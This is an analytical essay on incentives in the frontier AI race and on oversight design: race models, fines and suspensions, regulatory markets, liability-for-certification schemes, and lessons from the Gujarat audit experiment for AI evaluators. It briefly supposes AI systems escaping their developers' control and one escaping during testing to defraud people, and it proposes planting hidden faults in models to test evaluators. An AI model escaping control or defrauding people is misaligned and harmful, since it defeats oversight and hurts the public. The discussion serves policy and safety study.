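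Armstrong and colleagues warn that learning a rival is close behind makes a leader hurry. Automatically sharing everything the leader has is consistent with that warning, because it leaves the leader with no lead to defend.

Real openness would fall well short of this. Gan notes that delaying publication gives a lab a head start, that labs could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could also read the findings. His model also treats the danger as misalignment, so it leaves out the risk that someone uses published findings to build a weapon. That omission is serious because publication is hard to undo.

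Gan then applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab's hurdle stays at 8.25% and the race continues. Audits could still reduce the risk by increasing safety effort, but the calculation with a 25% safety share suggests that the reduction would be limited. Turning the same commitments into law would make them binding but still let each company set its own pace.

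That conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan set up the model, and it has no bearing on the quality of the audits. An auditor with the power to hold back an AI model would in effect limit speed, which is more than the accord requires.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% risk and the three companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the sensitivity of the contest to produce that share. Because the model assumes a race, it cannot show that labs race. It does show how strong the incentive to win the prize would have to be to explain a race at that speed, and what would happen without that incentive.

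The results depend on the assumptions. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap instead of 65%. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no setting of the contest reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the shared hazard alone push labs past a 50% research share. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than his. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, but labs with the original contest sensitivity would still race, at the maximum of 95%.

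The case for a common rule depends most on safety research working. If it produced no new knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and neither racing nor coordinated labs would slow down. Nobody knows the true rate of learning, and at half the assumed rate, Gan could not find an equilibrium in which all the labs behave alike.

The model is also biased in the other direction, because its common rule maximises the labs' own expected value and ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A regulator acting for the public would presumably accept more delay than the labs would choose together.

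### What people do in a race

These models assume that developers make calculated choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

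In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

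A player who won or tied the race could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The rules create a strong temptation, which is easiest to see in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Expected payoff, 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
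|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But a player who chooses Unsafe for a single round against a careful rival wins the whole prize at very little risk, which gives the rival a strong reason to respond. At 10%, racing is slightly better for both players, so there is no dilemma.

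The game builds on *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which gives exact boundaries for races with a very large prize that someone will win soon. If unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones, the players are collectively better off being safe when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. But they learn to be safe by imitating successful players only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, regulation helps because players develop unsafely even though they would be collectively better off being safe. Above 78%, they learn to be safe without regulation. Below 33%, regulation makes them worse off by holding back progress that was worth the risk. The model counts only the players' own payoffs, and including harm to outsiders would lower the risk at which regulation becomes worthwhile.

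By those boundaries, people facing a 60% maximum risk should have raced and people facing 90% should have been careful. In the experiment, both groups behaved almost identically, choosing Unsafe 56% of the time. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction that the higher risk would produce more Safe choices. Nor did the data support the prediction that people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would explain who chose Unsafe. In the table, one Unsafe round pays almost as well at 90% as at 60%, which may be one reason the first prediction failed.

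The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

In an exploratory analysis, the odds that a person chose Unsafe roughly doubled if their rival had just done so. This held in all the main regressions that included the rival's last move. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

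The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without a control for each player's first move (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more inclined to choose it again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fear of falling behind drives real companies, though it may well do so.

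These players also differ from frontier developers in ways that limit the comparison. They had a few pounds at stake and about nine rounds to learn the game. More importantly, each player's setback hurt only that player, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. People might take more risks when others share the harm, or fewer because they would feel responsible. Still, the players' response to rivals fits the idea that safety depends on believing that others are being safe too. It suggests that making a danger look bigger may change behaviour less than showing each side that the other is holding back.

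### Do customers reward safety?

Anthropic originally responded to the race by trying to make safety something that companies compete on, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". That approach works only if somebody pays for safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which one AI company sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. A safer model saves the agency money, so the agency will pay a higher fee for it. The AI company therefore profits from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. The agencies can also invest in safety themselves by training the model further on their own data.

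Competition pushes the agencies towards safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each one invests more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. If five agencies sell moderately similar products and accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas put their safety target about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit.

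Whether that is too much depends on whose welfare is counted. If consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products are included, the same firms are about 3% below the best level, and they exceed it only when their products are closer substitutes. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so the "best" level may not be best for the people who get hurt.

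The AI company is more likely to invest too little. Its safety work benefits every client, but it has to bargain with each of them and keeps only part of what they save. Suppose it keeps half and charges by subscription, and its safety data loses value when clients apply it to their own tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the model). If the clients also invest, the company does only about a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. The clients make up the shortfall at greater expense, because each repeats work the company could have done once for all of them.

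Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risk. This exclusion matters because clients can patch a chatbot that gives bad advice but cannot repair a model that escapes its developer's control. Customers also reward speed. Customers of the web host Vercel switch models so quickly that a developer with a better model has a strong incentive to release it immediately.

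Labs ignore their customers in Gan's model, and customers face no catastrophe in Tsoy's, so neither model shows which force would be stronger if both were present. Tsoy's example does suggest an answer for the worst risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't misstate the law on cancellations, but it has little reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, because it would bear almost none of the harm.

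## What rewards and penalties would change a developer's choice?

If customers will not pay for protection against the worst risks, someone else has to make safety the more profitable choice for developers. The obvious tool is a fine, and we can calculate how large it has to be.

### How large must a fine be?

Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a rule, and a regulator catches it with probability p and fines it F. The expected fine is p × F, so a developer that cares only about money will obey if

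p × F > G, or equivalently F > G/p

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion from earlier sales by skipping some safety tests, and the regulator catches one violation in five. The fine then has to exceed $10 billion to deter the developer. With a $9 billion fine, the developer would pay $1.8 billion on average and still gain $200 million by cheating.

Halving the chance of detection doubles the fine needed, to $20 billion at 10% and $40 billion at 5%. If the regulator also confiscates the $2 billion gain, the fine needed at 20% detection falls from $10 billion to $8 billion.

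The penalties in current AI laws are far below these figures. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 and $3 million for repeat violations under New York's law. A developer that stood to gain $2 billion would pay either one, even if it knew it would get caught. The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose model 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which reaches $10 billion only if turnover exceeds $333 billion. Even where the law allows a large fine, a company cannot pay more than it has.

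The formula assumes that the regulator never fines compliant developers. If it fines them with probability f, complying only reduces the chance of a fine from p to f, and the condition becomes (p − f) × F > G. With p at 20% and f at 10%, the fine needed doubles to $20 billion.

Regulators can also change G, for instance by making safety tests quicker and cheaper. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models ethics in the drug industry, suggests that if AI safety testing becomes too burdensome, companies may treat fines as a normal business cost. In its model, restoring compliance after an industry has nearly abandoned it takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it, which is a reason not to start with token fines and raise them later. The paper also proposes rewards such as priority review vouchers, which entitle a company to a faster official review. Such vouchers would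 be useful to AI companies only if AI models needed official approval before release.

Small penalties may achieve nothing. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates AI companies, users and regulators from 64 starting points. With weak rewards and penalties, every run ended in the same uncooperative outcome, while sufficiently strong ones produced the good outcome. This fits the deterrence condition, since a fine of half the necessary size leaves cheating profitable.

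Bad publicity can also act as a penalty. In the simulations of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), media coverage could push developers towards safety, but not if the coverage was unreliable or safety cost too much. Journalists probably have a low chance of finding a fault that shows up only in a developer's internal tests.

### Why a suspension can work where a fine fails

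Suppose the $2 billion comes from four extra months of sales at $500 million a month, and a regulator that catches the developer suspends its sales for T months. The developer gains four months of sales for certain and has a 20% chance of losing T months, so the suspension deters if T is more than 20. The monthly revenue cancels out, so the regulator needs to know only how much time the developer saved. To set a fine, it would have to know what the violation was worth, which the developer has every reason to understate. A suspension can also deter a developer that doesn't have $10 billion to pay a fine.

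But 20 months is much longer than most models stay popular. Among the web host Vercel's customers, a model loses half its use in about six weeks. A long suspension of one model would therefore cost the developer little if it could release the next one, so the suspension would have to cover the model's successors as well.

Fines are especially weak in a race. In a typical version of the race model by Han and colleagues, safe developers need 100 rounds of work to finish, each round brings in 4 units of income for the two competitors to share, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000. Income over those rounds totals 400 units, or 4% of the prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reports that the results hold even if unsafe developers sometimes get caught and lose everything they earned in that round. Speed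 matters more than this income in a short race. Such penalties do discourage unsafe development when the prize is very distant, because the income along the way is then most of what a developer has to lose.

Even a suspension can fail to deter cheating if too few violations are caught. In the earlier example of three developers competing for $90 billion, one that sped up alone raised its expected winnings from $30 billion to $40.5 billion. Suppose a regulator permanently disqualifies any developer it catches, and catches a cheater with probability p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p) × $40.5 billion, which falls below $30 billion only if p is above about 26%. At 20% detection, a permanent ban would not be enough. No penalty can take more than everything a developer has, so below some rate of detection, the regulator can deter cheating only by catching more violations.

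Permanent bans may also be unrealistic. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) note that it is very hard to bar a company from a market where it is already strong, and that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it broke competition law. They prefer to slow an offender to half the speed of a safe developer, though they would not rule out a shutdown for truly reckless conduct. The US government's action against Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 suggests that it is easier to stop one model than a company.

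### Developers that copy success

Real companies do not know p or G exactly, and they may imitate successful rivals instead of calculating. Evolutionary game theory models this kind of imitation. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions and others never do. After racing, developers tend to copy the strategy of those who did better, and occasionally one picks a strategy at random.

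An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the prize is so large that nothing else matters, the average payoffs per round, as a share of what a lone safe winner would earn, are:

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − r) | s(1 − r)/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than s(1 − r)/2, or r is greater than 1 − 1/s. For safety to spread, r must be higher. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a developer meets each kind of rival half the time. A safe developer's payoffs against the two kinds add up to 1/2, compared with 3s(1 − r)/2 for an unsafe one, so safety spreads only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer beats every safe rival outright, which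 is worth twice as much as an even contest.

These two boundaries divide the possible races into three regions:

| Best for the developers as a group | What they learn to do | Risk if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast | Risk if it is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Below 33% | Below 75% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 33% to 78% | 75% to 92% |
| Safe | Safe | Above 78% | Above 92% |

As before, intervention helps only in the middle region. Above it, developers already act safely because they fear disaster, and below it, a penalty would stop gambles that are worth taking under the model's assumptions.

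### When do penalties overshoot?

In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues let safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. Real developers might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. Punishment works surprisingly well even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. With s at 1.5, their formulas imply that a punishment removing three quarters of an offender's speed lowers the risk at which punishers outcompete unsafe developers from 78% to about 56%.

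The improvement is unstable, though. Once unsafe developers have gone, safe developers who never punish anyone do just as well as those who do, so they can gradually replace the punishers. Unsafe developers then return because nobody is left to punish them. A standing regulator avoids this problem if someone keeps funding it after violations have become rare.

When punishing takes little from the punisher and strongly affects the target, safe developers can drive out unsafe ones even when the risk is low, and the group loses worthwhile innovations. Rewards, which in this model speed up safe developers, did not have this side effect. But a reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, and developers who accept rewards without giving any always do better than those who give them. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown,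 and strong penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

That advice depends on who suffers in a disaster. Risks in the low-risk region are low only by the standards of developers who stand to lose nothing but their own winnings. When s is 1.5, the region includes a one-in-three chance of disaster. Bova and colleagues give an example in which large language models carry about a 50% risk of disaster and skipping precautions makes development four times as fast. Since 50% is below the 75% boundary, the model implies that regulation would mostly hold back worthwhile progress.

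Suppose a disaster also does outsiders harm equal to h times the value of the prize. Unsafe development is then bad for society as a whole if r is greater than (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). If h is 10, that boundary falls from 33% to 3% when s is 1.5, and from 75% to about 7% when s is 4. The other boundary doesn't move, because developers still ignore the harm to outsiders. Penalties are therefore needed in nearly all of the region where they had seemed to go too far. Bova and colleagues also found that regulation looked much better, and over-regulation mattered less, once they included harm to outsiders.

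Nobody has measured h, r or s for frontier AI. Developers could probably estimate s from how long their safety work takes, but h and r are much harder to estimate. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that existing models largely assume a winner-takes-all race and neglect the social context, including how users' trust affects development. They also say that few people have tried to quantify what AI regulation would achieve. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users who can decide whether to monitor an AI system, and still finds that weak enforcement allows unsafe development to persist, so that result looks fairly robust. The recommendation to prefer rewards under uncertainty does not look robust, especially if speed itself is dangerous, as it is in Gan's model, because the reward is to let safe developers go faster.

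### Regulatory markets

All of these penalties work better with a higher p, and keeping p high requires tests that improve as fast as the models. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can develop such tests themselves. They would create an industry to do it. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate.)

In a regulatory market, the government decides the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome, and requires every company in the field to hire one. Companies can choose their regulator and switch. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, says the key difference from self-regulation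 is that the government sets the outcomes.

In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose work justifies high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to help produce listed toxins. The group would decide what counts as "high confidence" and revise the standard as methods improve. These private regulators would then compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence would set the required level of protection.

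This works best when outcomes are easy to observe, as car accidents are, but a government cannot judge a regulator by catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose one private regulator leaves a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe and a careless competitor leaves 1%. After ten years, the first has a 99% chance of a clean record and the second has a 90% chance. The expert group would have to judge the regulators' tests instead of outcomes, and would again face the problem of knowing whether a test measures the danger.

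Frontier AI also has very few developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that a field with only two or three companies could hardly support several competing regulators. One advantage they claim is that a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but this advantage is small if there are fewer than ten companies.

### How to pay a private regulator

Good testing is expensive, so a private regulator needs a reason to do it. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay. Under a "bounty", the government pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed a violation.

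In their main example, careful regulation costs 1 unit more than careless regulation and catches 60% of unsafe companies, whereas careless regulation catches none. The payment is 1.2 units. Companies can see how careful their regulator is before deciding how to behave. The regulator's expected profit is:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
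|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The top row shows why bounties fail. A careful regulator deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. A careless regulator also earns no bounties, but it spends nothing. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and companies learn that they can be unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 5 units, a careful regulator would make a profit of 2 while companies were always unsafe, but it would lose 1 again once they started behaving safely.

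Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 units when companies act safely, and makes a profit of 0.2. A careless regulator lets unsafe companies through and has to return the payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful.

The bottom row shows a remaining weakness. If companies become safe out of habit, a careless regulator keeps the whole payment without doing the work. The quality of regulation can then fall until unsafe behaviour returns, which sometimes happens in the simulations.

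The scheme depends on the government finding out what the regulators miss, which the model assumes always happens. If the government discovers a miss only with probability d, a careless regulator keeps the payment the rest of the time, so a regulator gains from being careful only if the payment exceeds 1/d. With d at 20%, the payment must be more than 5 units instead of 1. This is the deterrence condition applied to the regulator. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme requires a government able to monitor AI companies independently, so the government would still have to pay to build its own expertise under a regulatory market.

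They also warn that a developer might reward its regulator for approving its systems, and that such rewards could outweigh anything the government offers, but their model does not include this. If leniency is worth $2 billion to the developer, it could easily outbid the government. The 60% detection rate is also an assumption, close to the rate that worked best in the model, and nobody knows what rate private regulators would achieve.

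Bounties also give regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations. They can arise without anyone planning them, for example if red-teaming companies win business mainly by publicising the flaws they find.

### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme that would reward developers with protection from some lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them, with an audit every year. In return, people harmed by someone's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a system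 escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

The value of this reward depends on how much developers expect to lose in court. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost $100 million a year, it should be willing to spend up to that much on certification. If it thinks courts will rarely blame it for what users do, the protection is worth little. A small company that could never pay a large claim also has little to gain from protection, however dangerous its models are. No one has good figures for these expected losses, so it is hard to predict which developers would join.

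Full protection would also remove the threat of a lawsuit where the harm is greatest. Ball suggests that the protection could be limited to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or the protection could disappear. Some such limit seems essential for catastrophic risk.

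The main objection to both Ball's scheme and regulatory markets is that regulators who compete for clients may do so by being lenient. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the credit rating agencies that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, after working without formal government oversight or liability for their errors. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed repeated warnings that the US aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. They hope that competing regulators will expose each other's cheating, but say the model cannot make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate.

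Ball's answer is to make a certifier's clients share the consequences of its leniency. If a certifier overlooks serious problems at one developer, the commission can revoke its licence, and all of its clients lose their legal protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. But the effect of this penalty also depends on how likely it is. Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $50 million and the legal protection is worth $500 million. The developer will avoid that certifier only if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 10%, and Ball intends revocation to be rare.

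The threat of revoking a lax certifier's licence may also weaken as the certifier grows. If it certifies most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share, though their concern is to preserve competition. But with six frontier developers and a limit of one third, each certifier could have at most two clients and would be very reluctant to upset either.

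## Who can check developers, and what keeps the checkers honest?

Companies usually pick their own auditors, pay them and decide whether to hire them again, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to one who doesn't. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in India, where economists changed how auditors were chosen and paid, then measured the effects on audit reports and pollution.

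### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution for the state regulator. On paper, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

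Before running the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) talked to regulators, auditors and factories, who all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories also paid only 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

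The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 in the old system and moved 233, at random, to a reformed one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
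- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor had been there.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying with the law.

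The reform cut these false reports by about 80% without bringing in more honest auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and those 15 reported more violations at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average also depends on a few extreme plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline significant.

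Honest audits led only the worst plants to clean up, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. When a plant was less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But auditors were already more honest in the first year, when accuracy earned them nothing extra. The bonus also looks too small to explain their honesty on its own, since an auditor who faked the readings would have saved about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs and lost at most 17,500 in pay. Auditors presumably also feared losing their place in the scheme, or their licence.

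The changes probably worked only in combination. Without re-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee or passed some of it back to the factory. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have benefited from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant against estimated benefits of $7,300, though the researchers call those figures tentative. It ran for only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

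### What carries over to AI?

AI developers have the same conflict of interest, but evaluations of their models are harder to re-check. A second inspector can measure a chimney's pollution, whereas nobody knows the true chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. A second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests or try different ones, but paying evaluators to agree could reward the wrong people.

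Suppose ten models each have a hidden fault. The usual tests find it in two of them, and a new method finds it in those two and three more. If the re-checker relies on the usual tests, an evaluator who also uses them will match the re-checker's results on all ten models and earn the full bonus. An evaluator who uses the new method will match on only seven and lose pay for correctly reporting the fault in the other three.

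One way around this is to create cases with a known answer. A testing body could train a model to have a particular hidden fault, mix it in with the real cases and see which evaluators find it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend that independent verification organizations take skill tests like those in forensic science, disguised as routine work if possible so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. Such tests would catch laziness and incompetence, but they would be less useful for judging whether an evaluator can find a fault that no one has thought of planting.

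Faked reports are also harder to catch when there are few developers and few assessments. An auditor in Gujarat who faked reports at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, would have had an 11% chance of escaping every re-check. At the same rate, an evaluator who did two AI assessments a year and faked both would have a 64% chance. Lowering that to 11% would mean re-checking about two thirds of all assessments. The suspicious cluster of readings just under the limit was visible only because there were hundreds of plants, and half a dozen frontier developers would not produce a pattern that clear.

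Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, whereas Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the developers' own staff. Random assignment could still work with three or four organizations, because its main purpose is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. But striking off a bad evaluator would be much harder if only two others could replace it. Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. A waiting period before they could take one would reduce the temptation, but might also discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming evaluators.

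Finally, AI models change faster than factories. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading developers release models about two months apart on average, and argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested. On 5 November 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. At Anthropic's recent pace, those 113 days were long enough for about four more models. A late report has limited use for judging a model, but it may still accurately describe how a company makes safety decisions, since companies usually change their procedures more slowly than their products.

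### Who pays, and who picks the evaluator?

Kalkar and colleagues' plan for verification organizations looks a lot like the Gujarat reform with more committees.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | Kalkar and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | A compulsory fund that companies pay into |
| Who picks the evaluator | The plant | The researchers, at random | A committee, by rotation or competitive selection |
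| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | An oversight body that does no evaluations itself |
| What pay depends on | Whatever the plant and auditor agree | Accuracy, in the second year | Completing agreed stages of the work |

They want the fund to be compulsory because voluntary funding lasts only as long as a company is willing to pay. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta funds the board through a trust, initially with $130 million over six years. The trust prevents Meta from dismissing board members, but it still depends on Meta for more money.

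Compulsory fees have good precedents. American drug companies have paid for official reviews of their medicines since 1992, and publicly traded companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. But those publicly traded companies still hire the auditors themselves, so their example supports the fee but not having someone else choose the auditor. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer to the full plan, because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

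Under the plan, a developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. The committee would judge bids on technical quality before comparing costs. This would let it match evaluators to the problem, which a purely random draw cannot do, but developers could lobby the committee. Drawing at random from the bidders that meet the technical standard would keep most of the benefit and be much harder to influence.

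The payment rule has a similar weakness. Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for favourable results or for finding more failures, which sensibly avoids the trouble with bounties. But paying for completed stages means careful and careless evaluators earn the same amount, at least until a quality review distinguishes them. Bad reviews could cost an evaluator future assignments or its licence, but that threat is weak when replacements are scarce. A bonus for finding planted faults would reward accuracy without encouraging evaluators to overstate problems.

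### What must a developer hand over?

In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the evaluator writes down in advance which version it will test, what question it wants to answer and what evidence it needs. The evidence might include training methods, test records, safeguards, usage logs and interviews with staff. The oversight body then decides whether the requests are proportionate. A company that objects must suggest an alternative, and if the two sides cannot agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. Evaluators would work in controlled environments that limit copying, and could lose their licence for mishandling secrets.

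Disputes over the findings would go to a separate panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. A protected reserve in the fund would pay for the panel, so neither the company nor the first evaluator could block it. The plan sets no deadline for resolving disputes. When a new model comes out every two months, a ruling that takes three months would be no more useful than no ruling.

An evaluator who still doesn't get the evidence needs a way to say so. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, and a fail requires proof of danger, a developer with a dangerous model has an incentive to withhold that proof. If a pass requires proof of safety instead, the evaluator has to fail every model with a gap in its records, and will come under pressure to guess. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be able to return a finding of "insufficient evidence" and to report separately what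 passed, what failed and what they could not assess.

If a failed evaluation blocks a release but a verdict of "insufficient evidence" doesn't, developers still gain by hiding evidence. For the most serious risks, the simplest rule is that insufficient evidence also blocks the release until the developer supplies what is missing. Evaluators would then be tempted to overuse that verdict, because it is the only one that nobody can easily prove wrong. The oversight body would have to check whether the missing evidence really mattered.

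In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, which is different from concluding that the model was dangerous. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. The finding could embarrass Anthropic into making a better case, but METR had no power to block a model's release.

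### Who gets to read the findings?

Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if someone needed to act on it. Businesses using a model would see the findings relevant to them. Standards bodies would get anonymous results pooled from many evaluations, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

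Giving an evaluator's full report to an oversight body, and only a summary to the public, protects trade secrets while ensuring that someone outside the company sees everything. But it leaves the public dependent on the oversight body. If that body is timid or short of staff, a damning report could sit in its files while the public summary mentions "limitations". Outside researchers, who may be the most likely to notice a bad test, also could not check the evaluator's reasoning.

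### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies with access like an employee's, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for the arrangement.

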